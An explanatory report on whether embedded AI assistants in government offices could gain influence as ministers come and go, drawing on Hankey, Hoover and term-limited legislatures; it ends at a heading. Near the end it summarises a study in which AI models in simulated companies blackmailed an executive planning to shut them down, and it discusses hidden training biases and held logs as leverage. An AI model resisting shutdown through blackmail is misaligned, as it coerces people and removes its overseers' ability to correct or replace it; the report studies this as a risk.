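# How embedded advisory AI systems could accumulate influence across leadership turnover

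## Leaders who leave and advisers who stay

An embedded AI assistant is a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that an organisation has connected to its documents and routines and uses in its daily work. Governments have started to put these assistants into the offices that prepare decisions for ministers, political appointees and elected members. Those people hold office for a few years, often much less, while the files, standard wording and software around them mostly stay. Sociologists and political scientists have long studied how this turnover affects the balance of power between politicians and permanent officials. Embedded assistants now raise similar questions about whether their influence over decisions could grow as leaders come and go, and how anyone would find out.

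### A minister's first week

Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister on 20 July 2026. By the end of that week, 82 ministers had taken up new roles, 24 of them in government for the first time, according to *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham’s government formation* by the Institute for Government, a London think tank that studies how ministries work. Imagine a first-time minister in this government who takes charge of local transport.

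A new minister's private office hands her a briefing pack. Officials wrote most of it before they knew who would get the job, and it lists the decisions due in the next month with a recommendation beside each. She also gets a folder of drafts that the last minister never signed: replies to MPs, a consultation paper and some clauses for a bill. Real ministers inherited much of this kind of work in July. The housing and communities department alone had five bills in the government's programme, and the Institute for Government noted that some bills now belonged to almost entirely new ministerial teams, although the policy work was well advanced. The last minister's special advisers, the political aides ministers bring with them, have gone. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026) explains that their appointments end automatically when their minister leaves or moves.

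Suppose also that the department has an AI assistant that has indexed the last minister's files. The new minister asks why the rural bus grant is set at its current level. The assistant replies with three paragraphs and links to the papers, faster than an official could have found the folder.

Under a long-standing convention recorded in the British government's Cabinet Manual, ministers do not see the papers of a previous government of another party, though officials do. The convention had no effect in July 2026, when one Labour government followed another. It would apply after an election that changed the governing party, and somebody would then have to decide whether reading an AI system's answer generated from those papers counts as seeing them.

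Meanwhile she has a lot to learn. Tim Durrant of the same institute wrote in *Burnham’s first reshuffle should resist a sweeping change of junior ministers* that half of all ministers were in new jobs after the September 2025 reshuffle. Each had to master a portfolio, get to know the officials and work out whether their priorities differed from their predecessor's. Departments slow down while ministers do this, so a tool that shortens the process has obvious appeal.

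### How long each of them stays

Staff at the Institute for Government keep a database of every British ministerial appointment since 1979. Secretaries of state, the ministers who head departments, have averaged a little over two years in a post, the staff reported in *What can think tanks learn from the IfG’s Ministers Database?* (2024), an article for the website Smart Thinking. Those who started before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union stayed two years and four months on average, and those who started after it stayed one year and three months. Shabana Mahmood, who took over the Home Office in September 2025, was its tenth head in ten years. Turnover can be even quicker among junior ministers. Baker and Nye, in *The IfG Ministers Database tells us a lot…*, counted 25 junior housing ministers between 1997 and 2024.

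A new American president has more than 4,000 appointed posts to fill, over 1,300 of which need the Senate's consent, according to the Brookings Institution's *Assessing President Trump's second-term staffing record* (2026). Just under 30% of the most senior White House staff left their positions during 2025, some of them for promotion. That was a lower rate than in 2017, when over a third left, but well above the first-year rate of any other president since 1981. The classic estimate of time in post dates from 1977, when the political scientist Hugh Heclo wrote in *A Government of Strangers* that about half of the top political executives stayed less than two years.

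The contrast between departing leaders and career officials is weaker than the phrase "permanent civil service" suggests, because senior officials also change jobs often. Senior British civil servants had spent a median of 2.3 years in their role in 2023–24, up from 2.1 the year before, according to Civil Service World's *‘Regrettable losses’ in senior civil service jump to 83%*. The Institute for Government's *Who runs Whitehall?* (2024) found that a third of permanent secretaries (the officials who head departments) and directors general had been in their current job for less than a year, and only 24% for three years or more. Since 2014 permanent secretaries have served five-year terms, which the prime minister may renew, according to a government written answer collected in Parallel Parliament's *Permanent Secretaries* (2025). Between the 2024 election and January 2026, twelve of the twenty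 heads of department changed.

So a senior official outlasts a minister by perhaps a year, though the comparison is rough because one figure is a mean and the other a median. Officials do stay in the organisation, however. Dunton's *Data reveals Whitehall’s churniest departments* gave average service of about 16 years at both the work and pensions department and the tax authority in 2019. Those figures are old and cover all staff, most of whom never brief a minister, but they fit the Institute for Government's finding that half of department heads had already worked near the top of the department they now run.

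Even the organisation may not last. On his first day, Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was barely three and a half years old, and split its functions three ways (Kattel, *The Moving Ministry*, 2026). Mass firings and resignations shrank the US federal workforce by about 250,000 people (Brookings, *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*, 2026). When so many experienced people leave, the organisation relies more on the records they left, and therefore on whatever software searches those records, to learn about its own past.

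### Influence, authority and being right

The rest of this report uses five terms as follows. A *leader* is an elected or appointed person who has authority to make decisions and leaves office after a limited time. *Turnover* is the replacement of one leader by another, whether or not the governing party changes. An *adviser* is a person, office, model or AI system that informs or drafts decisions without authority to make them. *Institutional memory* is what an organisation can still retrieve from people, files or software about its past decisions and the reasons for them. A *default* is the option that takes effect, or the text that remains, when nobody acts to change it.

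*Influence*, a harder term, means the difference between the decisions made with an adviser and those that would have been made without it or with a different one. The new minister's bus grant shows why the definition needs this comparison. The grant ends on 31 March. The assistant drafts a paper recommending one more year at the same rate, an official tidies it, and the minister signs.

The minister has all the authority in this case, as a British procedure shows. A permanent secretary who thinks a decision would spend public money improperly can ask for a letter of direction, in which the minister formally orders the department to go ahead (the Institute for Government's *Permanent secretaries* describes it). Once the minister has given that order, the official can do nothing more as an adviser.

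Nobody can tell from the signed paper how much influence the assistant had. If she would have renewed the grant anyway, with a note from an official or no note at all, the assistant had no influence over the outcome, even though it wrote every sentence of the paper. If she came in meaning to move the money to trains, and the draft set out three ways of renewing the grant and none of ending it, the assistant had a large influence. It would also have had influence if she had disliked the draft and renewed for three years out of irritation, because the definition does not require the adviser to get its way.

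Whether renewal was right is a separate question, which depends on who rides the buses. An assistant influences a minister as much when it talks her out of a bad idea as when it talks her into one. This is easy to forget because people tend to use the word "influence" only for the cases they regret.

All of this depends on what happens when nobody acts. If nobody signs anything, the grant lapses. But if someone adds a line to the standard form saying that schemes continue unless the minister objects within ten days, the grant will instead renew when the minister does nothing.

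An adviser's influence *accumulates* when it grows from one leader to the next. For example, an adviser might change one decision in ten under the first minister, one in eight under the second, one in six under the third and one in four under the fourth. If it instead changed one in ten under all four, its influence would have lasted, and might matter a lot, but would not have accumulated. People who worry about long-serving advisers mostly don't distinguish lasting influence from growing influence.

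### What the assistant is made of

"The assistant" refers to several parts with different owners and lifetimes. When an official asks for a draft on the bus grant, the software first adds standing instructions written by the system's operator. It then searches a document store and attaches the passages that most resemble the request, along with any notes saved from earlier sessions. The trained model receives all of this as one long text and generates a draft. The official puts the draft into the department's template, corrects it and sends it up for signature. After the minister signs the paper, it goes into the document store, where next year's search can find it.

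| Part | What it contributes | After a change of leader | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | General knowledge, style, tendencies of judgement | Stays | Goes |
| Operator's instructions | Standing orders on scope, tone and policy | Stay until someone edits them | Mostly stay, with some rewriting |
| Document store | Past papers and the reasons in them | Stays, unless a rule closes old papers | Stays |
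| Saved memory | Notes about a person, team or project | A leader's own notes may go; the team's stay | Stays if the department can export it |
| Templates | Headings, order of options, standard wording | Stay | Stay |
| Staff habits | What officials ask for, check and leave alone | Stay while the staff do | Largely stay |

Nearly everything in the table can survive a change of leader. More surprisingly, the last column shows that most of it also remains when vendors replace the model, as they now do every few months, even though the model is what people usually mean by "the AI". A department could go through four models in one minister's term and still get drafts that lean the same way, because the lean came from the papers or the template.

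*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) makes a similar split between model and store. It separates knowledge held in a model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) from records held outside it in logs and databases. Both persist unless someone arranges otherwise, whereas people forget unless they make an effort to remember. Dorri and Zwick argue that this difference creates power, because whichever side can retrieve the shared past can choose which episodes to bring up. Their paper is about firms and their customers, and it offers a theory without measurements. The minister is in one respect worse off than the customer, because she was not present for the history in question. But she has officials who were, and as long as they remain, they can tell her when a summary has left something out.

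The best public count of AI in American civilian agencies comes from the inventories that agencies must file. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than in 2024 and five times the number in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies with more than 15,000 employees accounted for 76% of the uses. Nearly 60% of the uses whose stage of deployment is known were still pilots or earlier. Outside contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses whose origin agencies disclosed, but agencies did not disclose the origin of most uses in the inventory. Agencies report their own uses, and better guidance on what to report probably explains part of the growth. A "use" can be anything from a tool that triages threats for the FBI to a system for health-care billing, so the total does not show how many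 assistants draft advice for a leader.

One change in the reporting rules could leave some AI advisers unflagged. In 2024 agencies had to flag uses affecting rights or safety that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. The 2025 rule covers "high-impact" uses that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome. If bus grants affected anyone's rights, the assistant that drafted the bus paper would plausibly meet the 2024 test, but it could fail the 2025 test because an official edited the draft and a minister signed. The effect so far looks modest. Of the previously flagged uses that Brookings could match across both years, 85% kept their flag and 32 lost it. In more than half of those 32 cases, the agency said the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses also lacked some of the safeguard information that the rules require.

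### The argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting accumulation runs like this:

1. Leaders change faster than the advice they receive.
2. An adviser that lasts has more of the organisation's past at its disposal than a new leader has, and it sets the starting point for decisions.
3. Newcomers, short of time and knowledge, defer to it.
4. Embedded AI assistants share these features.
5. So their influence grows as leaders come and go.

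The files, drafts and routines that make up the advice leaders receive change more slowly than the leaders do, but this is much less true of the people who give the advice.

Max Weber, the German sociologist, wrote in *Economy and Society* (1922) that the political master faces the trained official as an amateur faces an expert, whether the master is a monarch, a parliament or an elected president. He distinguished technical knowledge of a subject from the knowledge of facts and files that officials gain by holding office, and added that officials protect their advantage by keeping the second kind secret. An embedded assistant combines both kinds, since the trained model supplies a fair amount of technical knowledge and the document store supplies the facts and files. But the assistant could also weaken official secrecy, because a minister who can question the files directly depends less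 on the officials who used to be the only route into them. It might therefore reduce the officials' influence. Whether this strengthens the minister or just makes her rely on a different intermediary depends on whether she can check the assistant's answers.

The least secure premise is that new leaders will defer to recommendations, since they sometimes do the opposite. On the day Burnham abolished the technology department, he also scrapped the digital identity card programme, even though a bill for it was ready. Leaders tend to arrive with a few things they care about, and they are unlikely to defer to a briefing pack on those. If they do defer, it will be on the hundreds of other decisions, such as bus grants, where the recommendation is reasonable and they have little time. This is a guess, but experiments can test it.

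*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) comes closest to a theory of the likeness between assistants and long-serving officials. It treats the use of AI as delegation, in which a principal hands work to an agent it cannot fully monitor, and it lists dependency as one of three dangers. As a government runs down its own staff and skills in favour of the system, taking the work back gets harder. This raises what this report calls the *removal cost*, the time, money and lost work it takes to stop using an adviser or replace it. The paper's evidence comes from a survey experiment on public attitudes in Britain, which did not examine whether governments actually become dependent. Descriptions of efficient AI services raised people's trust in government and lowered their sense of control, and both fell sharply when the description mentioned problems such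 as irreversible dependence.

Even if all four premises hold, they do not show that the adviser's influence accumulates. An adviser that knows more than each new leader, and to which each new leader defers, will have large influence under every one of them, but perhaps the same amount each time. Its influence grows only if something carries over from one leader to the next and adds to what was there. One possibility is that the adviser becomes harder to remove over time. Another is the document store, because drafts that leaders sign become the precedents that later searches return.

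A toy calculation illustrates the second. Suppose the store begins with ten terms' worth of papers written by people, each new leader's term adds one more term's worth, and the assistant drafts half of the new papers. Its drafts make up about 5% of the store after one term, 17% after five and 25% after ten. The share keeps rising, ever more slowly, towards one half. A search that favours recent papers would speed this up. The calculation doesn't show that precedents sway ministers, and turnover can also reverse the process, since a new leader is the most likely person to order a clear-out.

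*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, raises a much broader version of this worry. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to run them. As AI takes over that work, institutions need people less, and the usual means of keeping them responsive, such as votes and labour, weaken. This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Each replacement can look sensible to those who make it, and losing influence in one domain makes the loss harder to resist in others. The argument concerns whole societies over a long period, and the process it describes has not been measured. It does suggest that an assistant's influence in a minister's office could grow without any person or AI intending it. The mechanism there is different, though, because the minister keeps full authority throughout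 and the supposed cause is her successor's ignorance of what she did.

Heclo made a strong case for permanence in a 1975 essay on the American budget office, under the name *neutral competence*. The term meant an official's readiness to give partisan superiors both cooperation and independent judgement, while staying uncommitted enough to do the same for their successors. On this view, somebody has to remember why the last scheme failed and be willing to tell a minister who would rather not hear it. Without such people, each new government repeats its predecessors' mistakes. An AI assistant will cooperate with whoever logs in, but a department would have to establish case by case whether it offers independent judgement, and whether it is uncommitted when its instructions and half its sources date from the last government. If it meets both conditions, a well-run department might have good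 reason to want its influence to last across leaders, and even to grow.

### Whose influence it would be

An AI assistant's drafts on transport might keep favouring the renewal of existing schemes under one minister after another. This tendency can have several sources, whereas the source of a human adviser's tendency is rarely in question.

The system's lean might come from the developer, whose choices in training made the model favour some kinds of policy. Developers, or people who tamper with their work, might do this secretly, which needs separate tests. The lean might also come from past officials. If the person who designed the bus grant in 2019 wrote most of the papers about it, a search will return that person's reasons long after they have retired. It might come from the current operator, since an instruction to follow existing policy unless told otherwise would be enough to cause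 it. Where a contractor runs the system, the minister may never have seen that instruction. Or the lean might come from the model itself, as a side effect of training that nobody chose, such as a tendency towards caution or towards agreeing with the documents it is given.

A lean that came from training, the 2019 papers and the instruction all look the same to the minister, but they need different fixes. A new model might remove the lean from training but would leave the 2019 papers where they were. Closing the old files would not change the instruction. An *influence audit*, which estimates how an adviser changed decisions, in which direction and to whose benefit, therefore has to examine the assistant's parts separately before it can attribute the influence to anyone.

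## Two officials who outlasted their leaders: Maurice Hankey and J. Edgar Hoover

No AI assistant has yet served a long line of ministers, but historians can study human officials who have, including two who stayed unusually long. Maurice Hankey was secretary to the British Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers that governs the country, from 1916 to 1938, under five prime ministers. J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI and its smaller predecessor from 1924 to 1972, under eight presidents. Hankey was an adviser in the strict sense, with no authority over anything the Cabinet discussed. Hoover commanded thousands of agents, so he counts as an adviser only in his dealings with the presidents and attorneys general above him.

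### The Cabinet before it had minutes

Before December 1916 nobody took minutes at Cabinet. Ministers met without an agenda, and the only regular account of a meeting was the letter the prime minister wrote to the monarch afterwards. Hansard's *Cabinet Secretariat*, the official report of a House of Commons debate on 13 June 1922, describes the old system well because several speakers had sat in Cabinet under it and they disagreed about whether it had worked.

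Herbert Asquith, prime minister from 1908 to 1916, said that only Cabinet ministers opened the door of the Cabinet room, and that prime ministers had to reprimand colleagues for secretly taking notes. He could not recall a serious dispute about what a Cabinet had decided. He had written the letters to the king for eight years, which may have influenced his view of their accuracy. Austen Chamberlain, who had sat in Cabinet in the early 1900s, remembered meetings that broke up with every minister asking his neighbour what they had agreed. Another member quoted Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, who had said in 1918 that ministers sometimes acted on what they thought was a decision and their colleagues then repudiated it.

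Departments also lost records when ministers left office. Ministers treated many papers that would now be official as their own and took them along, according to *Maurice Hankey* (2012), an article on the British government's history blog. A new minister in 1910 could not have counted on finding a predecessor's drafts.

David Lloyd George replaced Asquith in December 1916, while the war was going badly, and set up a War Cabinet of five. Hankey and an assistant attended its first meeting, on 9 December, as secretaries and wrote the record. Hankey, a former officer of marine artillery, had done the same work for the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated military planning. *9 December 1916* (2016), another article on the government's history blog, reproduces the official list of the new secretariat's duties, which were to record the proceedings, send decisions to the departments that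 had to act on them, prepare the agenda, arrange who would attend, and obtain and circulate the papers.

### What the secretary controlled

These duties sound clerical, and Chamberlain described them that way when he defended the office in 1922. Lord Robert Cecil, who had also sat in Cabinet, thought setting the agenda was much more than clerical work. If earlier business runs long, the Cabinet never reaches the items low on the list, so an item's position can determine whether there is a decision on it at all. Cecil wanted the prime minister to dictate the order personally. The order mattered more as business grew. The Cabinet met about 40 times a year before the war and 93 times in 1921. Chamberlain put the 1921 total at 339, including conferences and committees of ministers.

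Because the secretariat controlled the papers, other departments had a reason to want someone inside it. When Chamberlain was chancellor, he arranged for it always to include a Treasury official, whose job was to stop financial questions reaching the Cabinet before the Treasury had considered them. Cecil also suspected that committees asked the secretariat to draft their reports after an inconclusive first discussion, and pointed out that whoever drafts a report suggests the decision. Lloyd George denied this and said the departments usually wrote the reports.

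The secretary affected the conclusions more subtly. Chamberlain explained that when ministers had left a matter unclear, the secretary had to ask them what to record, and they had to make up their minds. Asking that question counts as influence as defined here, even if the secretary has no opinion on the subject, because it leads ministers to reach decisions in some meetings that would otherwise have ended without one.

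After the meeting, the secretariat sent each minister the written conclusion. Lord Eustace Percy, a government supporter with some experience of foreign policy work, thought the older practice was better. In his view, a foreign secretary used to return to his department knowing what his colleagues thought and why, so he could adapt when events changed. Now he had to follow a formula. Percy added that minutes are of real use only to people who attended the meeting. If so, a record is less useful to the ministers' successors, who were not there and have little else to rely on, than to the ministers who made the decision.

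Sir Henry Craik, a former civil servant, came closest to describing how influence could accumulate. He asked whether the secretariat and its minutes would pass from one Cabinet to the next. If they did, he argued, the secretariat would end up interpreting what earlier Cabinets had meant, while ministers came and went in front of it like the slides of a magic lantern. Lloyd George replied that the minutes recorded only decisions and never any individual's opinions.

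### A line in the minutes

Two years later, an instruction from one Cabinet did last after the ministers who had discussed it left office. In July 1924 the attorney general in Britain's first Labour government began a prosecution of John Campbell, the acting editor of a communist newspaper, over an article urging soldiers not to fire on fellow workers. The Cabinet discussed the case on 6 August, and the government dropped it a week later. Ramsay MacDonald, the prime minister, then told the Commons that nobody had consulted him about starting or withdrawing the prosecution. Hankey privately called this "a bloody lie", according to *Legal jeopardy*, Lexden's article on the government's fall.

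MacDonald apologised to the House on 8 October for what he called an unintended inaccuracy, as The Spectator (1924) reported. He still maintained that the opinions ministers had expressed were not instructions. His government fell over the affair. In December Stanley Baldwin, the new Conservative prime minister, announced that the Labour Cabinet had in fact issued an instruction barring the attorney general from undertaking political prosecutions without the Cabinet's approval. Baldwin's government thought this unconstitutional and ordered its removal, and The Spectator noted the general surprise.

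MacDonald remembered the meeting as an exchange of views. His successors, who had not attended, had a written instruction and treated it as the meeting's decision. MacDonald had strong political reasons for remembering the meeting as he did, and the secretariat's record may well have been accurate. But if the record was wrong, MacDonald was in a poor position to correct it because he was now in opposition.

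### Could anyone remove it?

Opponents made a serious attempt to abolish the secretariat early in its life. The Spectator (1922) had called on the next government to abolish it at once, and in June 1922, 111 members voted against its funding and 205 voted for it. Many of the opponents saw it as an instrument of Lloyd George's personal rule, particularly over foreign policy. Lloyd George predicted that whoever came next would keep it.

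Lloyd George lost office that October. According to Hansard, his successor, Andrew Bonar Law, told the Commons that he had cut the secretariat's staff very considerably and would move its budget under the Treasury's, but that Hankey would stay. By early December the government had cut 35 posts, one held by an administrator and the other 34 by clerks, typists, messengers and cleaners (Hansard, 1922). Baldwin, then chancellor, assured members that the government had "absolutely" abandoned the practice of using the secretariat for foreign negotiations. When asked whether the secretariat had ever been used for such negotiations, he said that, to his knowledge, it had not.

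The office had 114 staff in June 1922. By March 1923 it had 28, not counting messengers and cleaners, and was due to shrink to 22. The remaining staff still recorded the Cabinet's decisions, supplied secretaries to its committees and kept all its papers (Hansard, 1923). A few weeks later the government also made Hankey Clerk of the Privy Council, the much older body from which the Cabinet had grown.

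A hostile government easily shrank the secretariat but chose not to abolish it. In 1922 this was more likely because ministers found minutes useful than because the secretariat was already too hard to remove. Asquith was in the Commons and could have told anyone how to run a Cabinet without a secretary, so ministers could have gone back to doing that. By the time Hankey retired, few of them would have known how. If this is typical, an adviser is easiest to remove while people who worked without one are still around.

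### Where Hankey won and lost

Historians credit Hankey with a part in the decision to have warships escort merchant ships in convoys, one of Britain's most important decisions of the First World War. In early 1917 German submarines were sinking merchant ships fast enough to threaten Britain's food supply. Some junior naval officers took their concerns to Hankey, who turned them into a paper for Lloyd George arguing for convoys. The government introduced them and losses fell sharply. Philpott (2015), in the encyclopedia entry *Hankey, Maurice Pascal Alers Hankey, Baron*, also writes that Hankey influenced the decision and argued the case to a reluctant Admiralty.

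How much difference Hankey made is less certain. The Admiralty's staff came to support convoys in late April 1917, as sinkings reached their worst, and might have done so without him. Even if he brought the change forward by only a few weeks, that would have saved many ships. His influence here came from his position and owed little to turnover. He would listen to officers whose superiors would not, and he could reach the prime minister.

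Hankey pressed governments to give the wartime alliance a secretariat like Britain's, but had no success until November 1917, when the allies set up a Supreme War Council. Philpott doubts that Hankey led Lloyd George to any strategy he had not already chosen. Both men disliked the bloody offensives in France, and Lloyd George turned to Hankey for alternatives to the generals' advice. An audit that only counted how often the prime minister's decisions matched Hankey's advice would have overstated Hankey's influence, because part of the match came from Lloyd George choosing an adviser who agreed with him.

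The Channel Tunnel case is harder to judge. In 1924 about 400 members of the Commons said they supported building a tunnel. MacDonald referred the plan to the Committee of Imperial Defence and invited four former prime ministers to take part. He later told the Commons that most of those present had initially leaned in favour. The committee received a long summary of the question's history, a set of papers from 1920 and a new report from the military chiefs, and everyone came out against the tunnel, according to Hansard (1924). Hankey, who opposed the tunnel, was the committee's secretary. The inherited papers may have changed minds, but the military chiefs also advised against the tunnel in person at that meeting, so we cannot tell how much influence the papers had.

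In *The Whitehall Elite, c. 1919-1956*, a doctoral thesis on Hankey and his fellow department heads, Morphakis (2022) calls the power to block a policy *obstructive influence* and the power to bring one about *constructive influence*. Morphakis concludes that these officials were formidable personalities but had less influence than people have supposed, and that historians are more likely to overstate their influence than to understate it.

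Hankey's career isn't good evidence that influence accumulates either. He gathered posts and even vetted former ministers' memoirs. But *Maurice Hankey* acknowledges that his greatest years were arguably the first six, under Lloyd George. When he retired in 1938, his three main jobs went to different people.

### Hoover's files

Hoover also kept records that outlasted leaders, and at least once a new president made a decision based on an incomplete account of his predecessor's order. In May 1940 Franklin Roosevelt authorised wiretaps on people suspected of subversion or spying, but asked the attorney general to keep them to a minimum and to limit them as far as possible to foreigners. In 1946, the year after Roosevelt died, Attorney General Tom Clark wrote to Harry Truman asking him to renew and widen the authority. The letter quoted Roosevelt's order but left out the sentence containing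 these limits, and Truman approved. The historian Athan Theoharis traced the draft of the letter to Hoover. An aide discovered the omission in 1950 and prepared a correction, but Truman never issued it.

Roosevelt would have noticed the missing sentence, but Truman had no reason to look for it, so the change of leader gave the adviser an opening. The Senate's Church Committee, chaired by Frank Church, documented the episode when it investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, after Hoover's death. It found that FBI headquarters alone had built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files.

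Most FBI files sat in a central system that many employees could search. Hoover kept some apart, in his own office, under the label "Official and Confidential". In 1975 Attorney General Edward Levi told Congress that there were 164 of these files, and that 48 concerned public figures, including presidents and 17 members of Congress. Hoover's secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed another set in the weeks after he died and testified that it held only personal papers, which nobody can now verify. Hoover's nominal superiors could verify little while he was alive, because they depended on him to tell them what the bureau held.

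Presidents valued the information Hoover could get. The Church Committee reported that administrations of both parties, from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's, had asked for or accepted political information from the FBI. Dwight Eisenhower received reports on the social contacts of Eleanor Roosevelt and of a Supreme Court justice. Lyndon Johnson asked the bureau to check its files on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election. A president who made such a request got useful information, but Hoover then knew that the president had asked for it.

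The committee's account of John F. Kennedy's dealings with Hoover shows how ambiguous this could be. In February 1962 Hoover told the attorney general, the president's brother Robert, that a woman in contact with the White House was also associated with a leading gangster. On 22 March Hoover had lunch alone with the president. No record of the conversation exists. The last logged telephone call between the woman and the White House took place a few hours later. Hoover may have been doing his job, since a president would want to know about a risk like that. He may also have been letting Kennedy know what he had on him, and he could have used the same words for either purpose.

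Between 1969 and 1971 the FBI tapped the telephones of 17 officials and journalists for the Nixon White House. In 1971 William Sullivan, a senior FBI official who was falling out with Hoover, warned Robert Mardian of the Justice Department that Hoover might use the records of those taps against Nixon to keep his job. The administration had the records moved to the White House. The warning is hearsay, and Sullivan had his own reasons to make Hoover look dangerous. But Nixon's staff took it seriously, and this kind of leverage requires only that the leader believe in it. In a taped conversation that autumn, Nixon worried that Hoover, if forced out, might bring others down with him, including Nixon. Hoover remained in office until he died in May 1972.

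The secrets Hoover held were probably only part of what protected him. Nicholas Katzenbach, attorney general under Johnson, testified to the Church Committee that no attorney general could have imagined winning a fight with Hoover in the eyes of the public, Congress or the president. Hoover was famous and popular, so firing him would have been politically risky even if he had kept no secret files. Historians have found few outright threats, so they cannot say how much of his protection came from fear of disclosure and how much from his reputation.

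Hoover could also block a president by proper means. In July 1970 Nixon approved a plan, named after his aide Tom Huston, that would have allowed the intelligence agencies to open mail and break into homes. Hoover, whose bureau had done such things before, objected. He told the attorney general that the FBI would carry out the plan but would ask him to authorise individual cases. Nixon withdrew his approval within days of the order going out. Hoover had made it likely that somebody else's name would be on the authorisation, roughly as a British permanent secretary does by asking for a letter of direction.

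### Ten years and no more

In 1968 Congress required Senate confirmation for Hoover's successors, and in 1976 it limited each director to a single ten-year term. In a 1974 report on an earlier version of the term limit, the Senate Judiciary Committee said the proposal was meant to shield the director from undue pressure by superiors and to prevent another director from becoming too independent. Under the 1976 law, the president could still dismiss a director at any time without giving a reason.

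Hoover had faced a limit before, because federal employees had to retire at 70, an age he reached in January 1965. Johnson exempted him indefinitely by executive order. The ten-year limit has had one exception so far. In 2011 Barack Obama asked Congress to let Robert Mueller stay, and Congress created a one-off term of two more years, for which the Senate confirmed Mueller by 100 votes to none. Both times, leaders decided that it was a bad moment to lose an experienced man. But Johnson could act alone, whereas Obama needed Congress to agree. Mueller's extension also had an end date, which everyone kept to.

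| Director | In office | Years | How the term ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Webster | 1978–1987 | 9.3 | Left to run the CIA |
| William Sessions | 1987–1993 | 5.7 | Bill Clinton dismissed him |
| Louis Freeh | 1993–2001 | 7.8 | Resigned |
| Robert Mueller | 2001–2013 | 12.0 | Completed his extended term |
| James Comey | 2013–2017 | 3.7 | Donald Trump dismissed him |
| Christopher Wray | 2017–2025 | 7.5 | Resigned after Trump said he would replace him |

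Of these six, only Mueller lasted ten years, so the law has done well at preventing another Hoover but has protected directors from presidents rather poorly. The ten-year term did not stop Trump from dismissing Comey while the FBI was investigating links between Trump's 2016 campaign and Russia.

A fixed term makes a popular official easier to remove, because leaders can let the term expire instead of firing the official. It also guarantees that a successor eventually gets access to the files. But the files and the staff who know their contents remain, and a director can still misuse secrets while in office. Other measures addressed those problems more directly, including the guidelines Levi issued in 1976 for domestic investigations, permanent intelligence committees in Congress, and a 1978 law that brought national-security wiretaps in the United States under a special court.

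Britain never passed an equivalent law for cabinet secretaries, although Davis notes in *Tension at the top of government is not uncommon* that their tenures have become shorter recently. A similar limit on how long a department may use one AI model would achieve little, because vendors already replace models far more often than every ten years. An expiry date on saved notes, old instructions or the supplier's contract would come closer to what Congress did.

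### Useful knowledge and threat

Hankey and Hoover both knew things their leaders did not, and such knowledge can influence a leader in different ways. A prime minister might follow a secretary's advice because the secretary knows what the last Cabinet agreed and why, while a president might leave an FBI director alone for fear of what the director could tell the newspapers.

One way to tell whether an adviser's influence rests on useful knowledge or on threat is to imagine giving the leader a full copy of the adviser's files. Influence based on knowledge should shrink, since the leader can now look things up or ask somebody else to. Truman, for example, needed a full copy of Roosevelt's order. A copy hardly helps against a threat while the adviser still has the original. The threat disappears only when the adviser loses access or the secret is no longer worth keeping. Nixon's staff, for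 example, wanted the wiretap records out of Hoover's hands.

An AI assistant that takes minutes, as some in Whitehall already do, could plainly gain influence through useful knowledge. It has to turn a rambling discussion into a few conclusions. Chamberlain's secretary stopped the meeting to ask what to record, but an AI system that always generates a tidy conclusion could hide the fact that ministers never reached one. People who attended can correct the draft if they read it carefully. Once they have left office, their successors have only the text, much as Baldwin's ministers did in 1924. The remedy is for the people in the room to approve the minutes promptly, with the option of recording "no decision".

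AI minute-taking also risks creating a record of individual opinions, which Hankey's minutes were designed to avoid. Lloyd George could promise that nobody recorded those opinions, but software that makes minutes from speech normally starts with a transcript of who said what. If the department keeps the transcript, routine secretarial work will have produced a file that a rival, or a successor from another party, would want to read.

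Logs of officials' queries could be especially compromising, because people ask an assistant things they would not ask a colleague, such as what a basic term in their own brief means, or how to justify a decision they have already taken. If the operator kept the logs through several governments, they would reveal a lot about many people. Someone, such as an administrator, a hacker or an employee of the supplier, would still have to read them and want something in return for silence. Even without a threat, a minister might hesitate to cancel a contract with a company that holds years of her department's questions. That hesitation is conjecture, but it resembles the position Nixon thought he was in with Hoover.

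An assistant might also make a threat without anyone directing it to. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025) placed 16 AI models in simulated companies with access to email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials, and several other developers' models did so at similar rates. The researchers had built the scenario to leave few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use. Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Still, the experiment suggests limiting an assistant to returning drafts to the person using it. If it couldn't send email on its own, it could write a threat but would have no means of carrying it out.

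## American legislatures when experienced members leave

Hankey and Hoover were unusual men, and we can't observe how much influence they would have had under longer-serving leaders. American state legislatures allow a better comparison. Between 1990 and 1995, 21 states limited how long a legislator could serve, usually by ballot measure, and 29 did not. Legislators count as leaders here because they decide on laws and budgets and then leave. If newcomers defer to people who have been around longer, agencies, legislative staff and lobbyists should all have gained influence where limits forced experienced members out.

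Courts or legislators later removed the limits in six of the 21 states. In 2011, the other 15 most commonly allowed members eight years in a chamber, though some allowed only six and others twelve, according to the research review *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures and Their Applicability* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011). The limits could cause very high turnover. In Michigan, new members made up 60% of the lower house in 1998 and 84% of the upper house a few years later.

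### Two surveys of fifty states

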